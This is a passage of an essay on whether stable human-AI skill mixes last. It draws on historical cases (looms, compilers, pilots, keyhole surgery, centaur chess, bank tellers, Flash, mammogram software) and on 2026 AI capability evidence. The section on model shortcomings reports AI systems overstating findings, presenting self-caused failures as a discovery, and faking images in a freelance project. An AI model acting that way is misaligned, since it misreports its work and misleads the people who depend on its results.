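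Silberzahn (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, compares the third loom to AI output, since both give a person more to check. The looms were the same before and after, according to Bessen's records, although Silberzahn writes that the mill had bought new, more efficient ones. The weavers therefore had a year and a half to master a machine that stayed the same, while programmers rarely have that long with an unchanged AI tool. A weaver could also learn the job in about a year, whereas a surgeon trains for more than a decade.

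### Trial and error in French cotton mills

Spinning needed even more reorganisation. Spinners had worked at home, making one thread at a time on a wheel. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors built machines that spun many threads at once. These usually needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring the work into mills. At first nobody had a standard way to lay out a mill or pay its workers.

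*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses surveys of French spinning mills to trace how the industry learned to organise production. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Productivity rose by 82 percent over those years, mostly because the worst mills disappeared. Productivity also rose in metallurgy and paper-making, which had used factories for centuries, but there good and bad factories improved together. Since all three industries were getting better machines, the contrast suggests that the spinning mills' special problem was organisation.

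Floor plans of 59 mills show some of the owners' experiments with design. Before 1820, they built mills up to seven storeys high, in shapes from long and thin to square. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as they were wide. Fewer floors reduced the danger from fire, and a longer building suited the machines better. Mills close to this design were also more likely to survive until the 1840s.

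Mill owners took just as long to work out how to pay workers. Home spinners had been paid by the piece, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, so each person's contribution was hard to measure. Some owners paid whole teams, and others hired families as a unit. Juhász and colleagues cite the historian Michael Huberman's estimate that efficient ways of managing spinners took two generations to develop. Around 1830, British mills settled on efficiency wages, set above the going rate to encourage good work. By about the same time, mill layout had become so standard that few owners needed to design their own.

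That is 50 or 60 years after the first machines, and the machines improved only gradually in the later decades. The next major machine, the self-acting mule, did not spread widely until the 1840s. The knowledge that settled was mostly that of owners and managers, and these records contain little about what the spinners had to know.

Mills improved mostly because bad ones closed and new owners built better ones, and individual mills improved little. Some copying probably helped, because in 1806 mills close to a highly productive mill tended to be more productive themselves, though this pattern had largely faded by 1840. Software companies can replace each other in a similar way. Hospitals rarely close just because they have organised their work badly, so medicine would have to rely more on copying, and good practice could take longer to spread.

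### Compilers and the programmers who distrusted them

In the early 1950s most programmers wrote in machine code or in assembly language, where each line usually stands for a single machine instruction. They chose every instruction themselves and decided where in memory to keep each number. A compiler makes these choices automatically as it translates a program written in something closer to algebra. In 1954 John Backus and a team at IBM started work on one of the first widely used compilers, for a language called FORTRAN, and they released it in 1957.

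Programmers doubted that a machine could write efficient code. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978), Backus recalled that they saw programming as a creative art, and that they had good reason for doubt because earlier automatic systems had made programs run five or ten times slower. The FORTRAN team put efficiency first because it feared that users would reject the system if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. Users adopted it quickly. In a survey of 26 computing centres in April 1958, more than half were using FORTRAN for most of their problems.

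Assembly language lasted longer where memory was scarce or a program had to control the hardware directly. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the first versions of the Unix operating system in assembly language and rewrote its core in C, a higher-level language, in 1973. Some game programmers still relied on assembly in the 1990s. Today a few specialists write it, for example in cryptography and video compression, and compiler writers have to know it well. Many computer science students study it briefly in a course on how computers work.

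Most programmers therefore lost the habit of choosing instructions and memory locations. They could still break a problem into steps and find out why a program gave the wrong answer, and they learned a high-level language and its libraries of ready-made code. The change took only a few years in scientific computing but closer to two decades in operating systems.

This mix of skills lasted largely because programming languages changed more slowly than compilers. The first official FORTRAN standard appeared in 1966, and someone who had learned the language could move to a better compiler or a new computer without relearning much. This is the best historical evidence that a skill can settle while the tool behind it keeps improving.

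The compiler precedent gives less support to the prediction that checking AI output will be the lasting human job. Programmers soon stopped reading most of what their compilers produced because it was nearly always right. They could rely on it partly because a programming language defines fairly exactly what each program should do. A request to a coding agent in ordinary English usually leaves much more open, so even if the agent's code has no mistakes, someone still has to decide whether it does what they wanted.

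### The airliner flight deck

Aviation went further than programming and kept an old skill by law. Many long-distance airliners of the 1950s carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator, and automatic monitoring of engines and other systems later replaced the flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and new designs since then have had a crew of two.

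Today's pilots program a flight computer and spend most of a flight monitoring it. They still usually take off and land by hand, and must take over if the automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots stalled it and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

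Researchers disagree somewhat about which skills fade. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument reading were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

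Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had less reassuring results on hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), they had 126 airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Pilots who flew short routes, and so landed more often, generally did better than long-haul pilots. The two studies are reasonably consistent if hand-flying weakens but remains usable, while the reasoning behind it deteriorates more seriously. The earlier study's sixteen pilots are too few to be sure of that.

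US rules on practicing manual flying came about thirty years after the two-pilot crew became the norm for new airliners. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover from a dangerous situation, and encouraged more flying by hand. Later that year it required simulator training in manually flown departures and arrivals, recovery from a full stall, and flight without reliable airspeed readings, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. A profession can therefore settle who does the work long before it settles how to keep them competent.

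The arrangement has lasted because regulators approve both the aircraft and the training, and airliners stay in service for decades. Manufacturers have put it under some pressure by proposing to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise. The rules may also preserve the wrong skills. If Casner and colleagues are right, an hour spent working out the aircraft's position without a map could help pilots more than another hour of holding it steady by hand.

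### Keyhole surgery

Surgeons have been much more willing to let an old skill decline. In keyhole, or laparoscopic, surgery, they work through small cuts using a camera and long instruments. They still need to know the anatomy and when to operate, but they also have to learn to judge depth from a screen. They get less practice at operating through a large incision. Keyhole gallbladder removal spread rapidly from the late 1980s. About twenty years later, board certification for US surgeons began to require a separate test of laparoscopic skills.

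Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger surgeons who did not know how to open the abdomen would be unable to deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he thinks the loss of that skill turned out not to matter much. He says "they don't need to open the belly", because the technology can now handle many of those complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

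Studies of training support the first half of this story. Anne McCoy and colleagues, in *Are Open Abdominal Procedures a Thing of the Past?* (2013), examined the operations that US trainees recorded between 2000 and 2011 and found a shift from open to keyhole versions of common abdominal procedures. Kenneth Sirinek and colleagues were worried enough about the decline in open gallbladder and bile duct surgery to call their 2016 paper *Who Will Be Able to Perform Open Biliary Surgery in 2025?*

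The second half is only partly true. Surgeons have found ways to finish some difficult operations without a large incision, for example by removing only part of a badly inflamed gallbladder. But in US hospital data from around 2000, Edward Livingston and Robert Rege found that surgeons had to switch to open surgery in roughly 5 to 10 percent of keyhole gallbladder operations. Some patients with heavy internal bleeding also still need immediate open surgery. As surgeons use keyhole methods for the easy cases, the remaining open operations tend to be hard ones, which are bad for beginners to learn on.

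Records of what trainees have done cannot show how well they would cope in an emergency, and Chehade gives no figures on patient outcomes. It seems that most surgeons need less open-surgery skill than their teachers did, while hospitals still need some who are highly skilled in it. That arrangement could be stable, provided someone makes sure those surgeons get enough practice.

### The accountants who forgot

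Losing a skill is easier to manage when people know they are losing it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that once they lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Up to that point the mix would have looked settled. The same people had used the same kind of tool for years, and they had little reason in their daily work to notice what they could no longer do. A later study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), also based on an accounting firm, found that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss while the automation is running. Airline pilots regularly have to handle simulated failures, so an airline has some chance of noticing lost skills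 sooner.

Forgetting a routine task may do no harm if the tool is always available, but it makes the tool harder to give up. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population whose members choose between using AI and working independently, and whose skills erode as they use AI. In the model, erosion affects whether people can go back to working without AI, but not the point at which they take it up. Two populations with the same level of AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between people who still work without AI and people who rely on it. An employer who wants to be able to go back would therefore need to know who could still do the work unaided, not just the average test score for the whole staff.

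## Past cases in which the mix dissolved or kept changing

Weavers, pilots and surgeons kept a large part of their work for decades after machines arrived. Chess players who teamed up with computers had an advantage over computers alone for about ten to twenty years, and even in that time, what they needed to know changed several times. Players call these teams "centaurs", a word Amodei borrowed for software. The chess evidence is unusually good because organisers keep a record of almost every game.

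### Freestyle chess, 1998 to 2017

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man using a PC running chess software. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, leaving the players to compete on long-term plans and new opening ideas.

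In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, did not reach the quarter-finals. One computer playing without human help did, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then outclassed it.

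The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with the ratings of ordinary club players. They describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked two or three possible moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared how different chess programs, called engines, evaluated the moves. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the decisive match against a grandmaster, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games, and a move that the opening books underrated, taken from an old correspondence game.

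Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. "Weak" is a little misleading, because Cramton and Stephen were modest chess players but experts in chess engines, and many grandmasters at the time were not experts in engines.

Computers playing alone soon caught up. At the sixth freestyle tournament, in 2007, a 32-processor machine running the engine Rybka without human help came first in the qualifying stage, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, later used a newer engine to compare moves from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with those of computers playing each other in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's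 top choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

The best direct comparison comes from a 2014 tournament whose 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave everything to an engine. The tournament's director, Arno Nickel, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, which is about 56 percent of the points. But centaurs had played White, which moves first, more often than Black. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so they would have scored about 54 percent if they had played each colour equally often. A team led by Anson Williams, an experienced freestyle player, won the event, as The Week in Chess reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

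Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, so Nickel inferred that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. They could also compare engines and choose which lines to analyze for longer. One game from the tournament shows how much time this could save. Black had a winning attack that required sacrificing a rook about ten moves before the benefit appeared. The engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the right first move even slightly ahead of the alternatives, while Stockfish took three. When someone entered the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the key sacrifice from the new position in about half a minute. The human playing Black had trusted the engines' first evaluation and missed the win.

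Nickel notes that human players also hindered their centaur teams by losing time operating the software, making clerical mistakes and interrupting searches that would have found the right move.

By 2017 the advantage had more or less gone. During a $20,000 tournament that year, a participant calculated performance ratings in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, excluding obvious accidents such as mouse slips. Among entrants who had played all 20 rounds so far, the engine Zor came first, with centaurs close behind. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion among players afterwards, the same participant still thought centaurs were better than engines, but by so little that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

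Each human contribution shrank for a different reason. Opening preparation lost value once engines could defend almost any reasonable position. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a computer-generated opening library, wrote in the same discussion that from about late 2015 he no longer found openings too difficult to solve by calculation, apart from a few types of blocked position. Choosing between engines helps only if they have different weaknesses. It mattered less from 2007 to 2010, when Rybka was far ahead of its rivals, more in 2014, when several good engines competed, and presumably less again once they all played nearly flawlessly. Directing the search saved less and less time as faster computers and better programs found the hidden moves themselves.

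### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Decisive games have almost disappeared from the world championship of correspondence chess, where the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines. Players have days to think about a move, so if people can still add anything to the engines' play, they should be able to do it here. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America, and those for the 33rd come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

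| World championship final | Years | Draws | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 80 of 136 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

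The 32nd final fits the trend once one player's games are excluded. It had 17 decisive games, but Steffen Bock lost 13 of them, and *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a titled correspondence player, explains that he had withdrawn. Without his games, 116 draws and four decisive games remain, a count that *32nd ICCF WC statistics* also gives. According to the blog post, two of those four were decided by one-move blunders and in another the loser resigned a level position, which leaves one game in 120 won by better play.

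Jon Edwards, an American, won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win was against Bock, and the other came from one of the two blunders, which Edwards attributes to a clerical error. Three other players also finished on nine points. One of them, Sergey Osipov, had won the only properly contested game but lost the tie-break to Edwards by a quarter of a point.

In the next final, all ten decisive games resulted from the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, during play. The other 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves, and the ten credited with a win against Dronov shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, just over half its games had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani's 2026 report as commissioner.

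Organisers have started to change the rules in response. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel puts the draw rate in many tournaments at about 98 percent and announces a trial of a scoring system that gives three points to the player who ends a drawn game with more material and one point to the opponent. People still want to play, and entries to the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. However, the ICCF could not find the usual 17 qualified players for the 34th final and started it with 15.

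### The case that people still add something

The draw rate could be high even if the humans contribute something. Two equally good centaurs would draw with each other, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can beat a sufficiently careful opponent. To measure the human contribution, somebody would have to play centaurs against engines with the same hardware and time. The freestyle tournaments came close to that, but they used much shorter time limits, and engines have improved a lot since.

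In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards argues that human players still matter. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that engines rated as bad, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a piece. When Edwards played the line forward several moves and restarted the search from there, the engines evaluated the position as winning for him. He uses the computer to test his own ideas, and he thinks engines are still poor at planning over dozens of moves when the pawns are locked in place.

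But his evidence is a few years older than his conclusion. The wins he describes in detail began between 2014 and 2017, before the engines based on neural networks. In a second article from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards is much gloomier and writes that these engines have changed everything. His main example is his game against Osipov in the final. He had a four-step plan to force Osipov's pawns forward, and the second step alone took about 40 moves. The third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and they drew after 119 moves. The Spectator notes that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game.

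Another strong player had misjudged the same change a few years earlier. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview with Nastasio (2018), Wolff Morrow correctly predicted that draws would soon take over, but he doubted that self-taught engines such as Leela could catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence games. Edwards credits Leela, among other engines, with transforming the game.

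*Stockfish vs. Stockfish* suggests that a centaur, a human playing with a chess engine, might be very slightly stronger than the engine alone if the person is an expert, works diligently and knows when not to interfere. That seems about right, though the gain is very small for the expertise required.

Chess is a poor guide to how long human-AI teams will last in paid work. It has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. A hospital can't generate patients that way, and a software client often doesn't know what a good result would be until someone builds it. Work also has no equivalent of the draw, which stops a better player from getting a better result. And someone has to take responsibility for a failure at work, unlike a lost game.

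Other differences suggest that AI could replace people sooner in paid work. Edwards could spend thousands of hours on a tiny advantage because he enjoys chess. An employer would compare that advantage with the cost of his time, and would probably stop paying him well before the advantage reached zero.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers who survived automation. Cash machines took over their most common task, handing out money, and US banks had installed about 400,000 of them by 2010. Yet in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor reports that the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The US labour force grew by more than 40 percent over those years, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

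Bessen argues in *Toil and Technology* that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Those figures imply that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7 percent, because the new branches made up for most of the loss. Cash machines may not be the only reason banks opened more branches, since US states and Congress were also removing restrictions on where they could open them.

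In the meantime, tellers came to spend less time counting cash and more time solving customers' problems and selling them loans, credit cards and investments. Some banks combined the teller and adviser roles into one job, called a "universal banker". Around 2007, an observer could reasonably have called this a settled mix of skills, with machines handling cash while people dealt with customers.

Then fewer customers came in. From about 2009, US banks let people deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone, which removed one of the last common reasons to visit a branch. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of households with bank accounts who managed them mainly by phone rose from under 10 percent in 2015 to nearly half in 2023. Banks closed about a fifth of their branches after 2009. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 600,000 tellers in the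 late 2000s and about 350,000 in 2023. Mergers and cost-cutting after the financial crisis also contributed, so phones probably account for only part of the fall.

The cash machine made bank branches more profitable by automating a task done inside them, but phones later reduced the need for branches. Someone who studied only how well cash machines were improving would have missed this threat.

### The end of Flash

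Programmers lose particular skills much faster than tellers did, and often with less damage. Adobe Flash was a set of tools for making animations, games and interactive websites, and many programmers specialised in it in the 2000s. In April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, published a letter explaining why the company would not allow Flash on iPhones and iPads. Websites began moving to open standards that worked on phones, and Adobe ended support for Flash Player at the end of 2020.

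In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, John Horton and Prasanna Tambe used data from a large online freelance market to study what happened to Flash specialists. Demand for Flash fell steeply after the letter, but the hourly wage for Flash work did not, because the supply of programmers fell too. Existing specialists moved to other skills and newcomers avoided Flash, so the number of people competing for each remaining job stayed about the same.

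That is reassuring, but the result concerns the price of Flash work, and some individuals may still have lost out. The programmers most likely to move were younger, less specialised, or already had other skills. Someone who had spent ten years working only in Flash was in a worse position. The switch was also fairly easy for many of them, because Flash's programming language was closely related to JavaScript, which most websites use.

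Skill in Flash disappeared within a few years, while the general ability to program kept its value. Much the same could happen to knowledge of a particular coding agent. Before its decline, Flash had at least been marketable for more than a decade, which was plenty of time to earn back the cost of a course.

### The first computer aid for mammograms

Radiologists routinely used software to help them read breast X-rays for years before large studies found that it wasn't helping. US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. Early studies were encouraging because the software marked most of the cancers that radiologists had overlooked in old images. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using it for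 about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The early studies had not tested what busy radiologists would do with the marks. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so nearly all the marks were false alarms. Joshua Fenton and colleagues, in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), followed 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20 percent. Fenton's team found no clear improvement in cancer detection.

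*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) is fairly good evidence against the possible objection that radiologists were still learning to use the system. It covered more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, and cleared healthy women at almost the same rate either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the women may have affected the results, but they seem unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

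A British trial by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), was more favourable to the software. It compared one reader using the software with two readers, the usual British practice. Both methods found about the same number of cancers, though the single reader called back slightly more women for further tests. The software may therefore have had some value as a substitute for a second doctor, while adding little when given to a doctor who already worked alone, as it mostly was in US clinics.

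Today's AI for breast screening is much more accurate, so these results don't apply directly to it. But the older software would have passed all three tests for a settled mix. Radiologists learned it once and kept using it in much the same way, the practice became a norm, and the doctor was plainly still needed. Yet the software added cost and had no measurable benefit for US patients, which the three tests would not have detected.

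### Comparing the cases

Three features might explain why some mixes lasted and others did not. In the table, the first four cases are the lasting ones.

| Case | Did the tool stop improving? | Could the tool take over the human part? | Did law or customers require a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | No, but it improved slowly | Partly, over many decades | No |
| Compilers | No | Not the choice of what to program | No |
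| Airliner automation | No, but regulators slowed changes | Partly | Yes, by law |
| Keyhole surgery | No | No | Yes, by law |
| Chess engines | No | Almost entirely | Only in correspondence events |
| Cash machines, then phones | A new tool arrived | Most routine transactions | Customers did, until they had phones |
| Flash | Its owner abandoned it | No | No |
| Early mammogram software | It improved little | No | Yes, by law |

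The first feature explains less than one might expect. Compilers improved for decades without disrupting programmers' skills, because the languages stayed much the same. The mammogram software was stable and didn't help. It seems to matter more whether each new version requires people to do something different, as new chess engines did every few years.

The second feature fits chess very well. Human players lost their place because engines became able to do, one after another, the things people had been doing for them. It fits bank tellers less well, because phones reduced the number of customers in the branch to advise but did not take over the advising.

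Legal requirements clearly kept pilots and radiologists in their jobs, but they could not ensure that people and automation worked well together. Customer preference protects jobs less reliably than the law does. Many people wanted to deal with a bank teller until they had a more convenient option, and then their preference proved weaker than banks had assumed.

This comparison is seriously biased because it sorts the cases by outcome and then looks for features that explain the difference. With eight cases and three features, some pattern would almost certainly appear by chance. The second feature is also close to circular. It is now obvious that chess engines could learn strategy, but in 2005 even an expert like Kasparov still saw it as the human's part of the team.

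Whether a mix counts as lasting also depends on when it is judged. In 2007, bank tellers would have counted as a lasting case, and centaurs (humans playing chess with computer help) might have too. Some mixes that look permanent today may also end later.

The cases people remember are also unusual. Chess and bank tellers are famous because their outcomes surprised people, while a mix of skills that lasted six months in one office probably left no record. A fairer test would list, before anyone knew the results, every tool that entered a set of occupations in a given year, and follow them all for several decades.

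## Whether AI tools are maturing

Radiologists who learned the first mammogram software could use the same skill for years because the software hardly changed. The forecast that today's skills will settle assumes that AI tools will mature too, but people use "mature" in three senses. A tool's ability can level off, as the pocket calculator's did long ago. Its ability can keep rising while people use it in the same way, as happened with compilers. Or adoption can be complete, so that everyone who is going to use the tool already does and organisations have finished rearranging their work around it.

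A stable way of working matters most for skills because it keeps training useful. Working methods would probably stabilize if AI tools stopped improving, but they could also stabilize while the tools continued to improve. Complete adoption doesn't guarantee stability. Chess players kept changing how they used engines long after nearly all serious players had one. Cash machines had matured in every sense by 2007, but tellers' work changed again once customers had smartphones.

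### How fast ability is rising

AI's ability shows no sign of levelling off. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

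The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

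METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, waiting for progress to slow on its own would be risky for a profession, because each better model helps build the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work because it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. As the Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026), human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

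| Date | Best system | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

In the July test, Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3 percent, so the last rise in the table depends heavily on one model. US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent.

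Better models explain only part of the increase. For the July test, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. Employers may not care whether an improvement comes from the model or its setup, but the difference matters when extrapolating the trend.

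### Where the models fall short

AI models did much worse in other tests from the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training language models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments, so a useless method could look better by chance, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

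Newer models that came out before Owen and Bye had finished writing still did not fully match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. But this was only one method in one field, and few programmers ever have to invent a training technique. The result is better evidence about AI researchers' jobs than about ordinary programming, and it has almost no bearing on medicine.

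Epoch AI also tested models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round of tests and reports that even the newest models did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

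Models generally do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI also struggled to judge the freelance projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the true figure. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had faked the images, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model.

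Company records suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do reliably at work. METR often reports a "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal research work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

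OpenAI also found that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. This can fit with the twelve-minute figure because succeeding about half the time is much easier than succeeding 80 percent of the time. Performance also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on models in training but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

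One problem with Naam's comparison, which Naam discusses, is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Time horizons are also hard to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

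An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an afternoon still needs someone who can tell which attempts succeeded. If AI tools become more capable without becoming reliable, that would therefore fit the forecast, at least on the continued need for people.

### How often the tools change

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By July Anthropic had reached Opus 4.8, and by October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Opus 5.5 as joint leader on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Users can also lose a tool suddenly. In June a US export-control directive took Fable 5 out of public use (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

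Changes in how people work are better evidence of skill turnover than version numbers, because many upgrades require no new training. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a trial of AI's effect on software developers that became unreliable, partly because developers avoided work they would have to do without AI and partly because some ran several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents all day, often in several sessions at the same time. Supervising several agents is quite a different job from accepting or rejecting one assistant's suggestions.

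Researchers could test this directly by giving today's coding agent to two groups of programmers, one trained on last year's version and the other on the current one. If the first group did about as well as the second, the way programmers work with the agent would be fairly stable, however many versions had come out in between.

Adoption is not complete either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this growth may come from existing customers spending more, but the market still seems to be expanding.

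### The case for a brief partnership

Slashdot reports that Dario Amodei based his prediction of a very brief centaur phase on what happened in chess. He gave fuller reasons for expecting rapid automation in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

In the interview, Amodei expects AI to be able to do software engineering from start to finish within one or two years. He describes a series of stages that people tend to confuse:

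- AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code, and then all of them.
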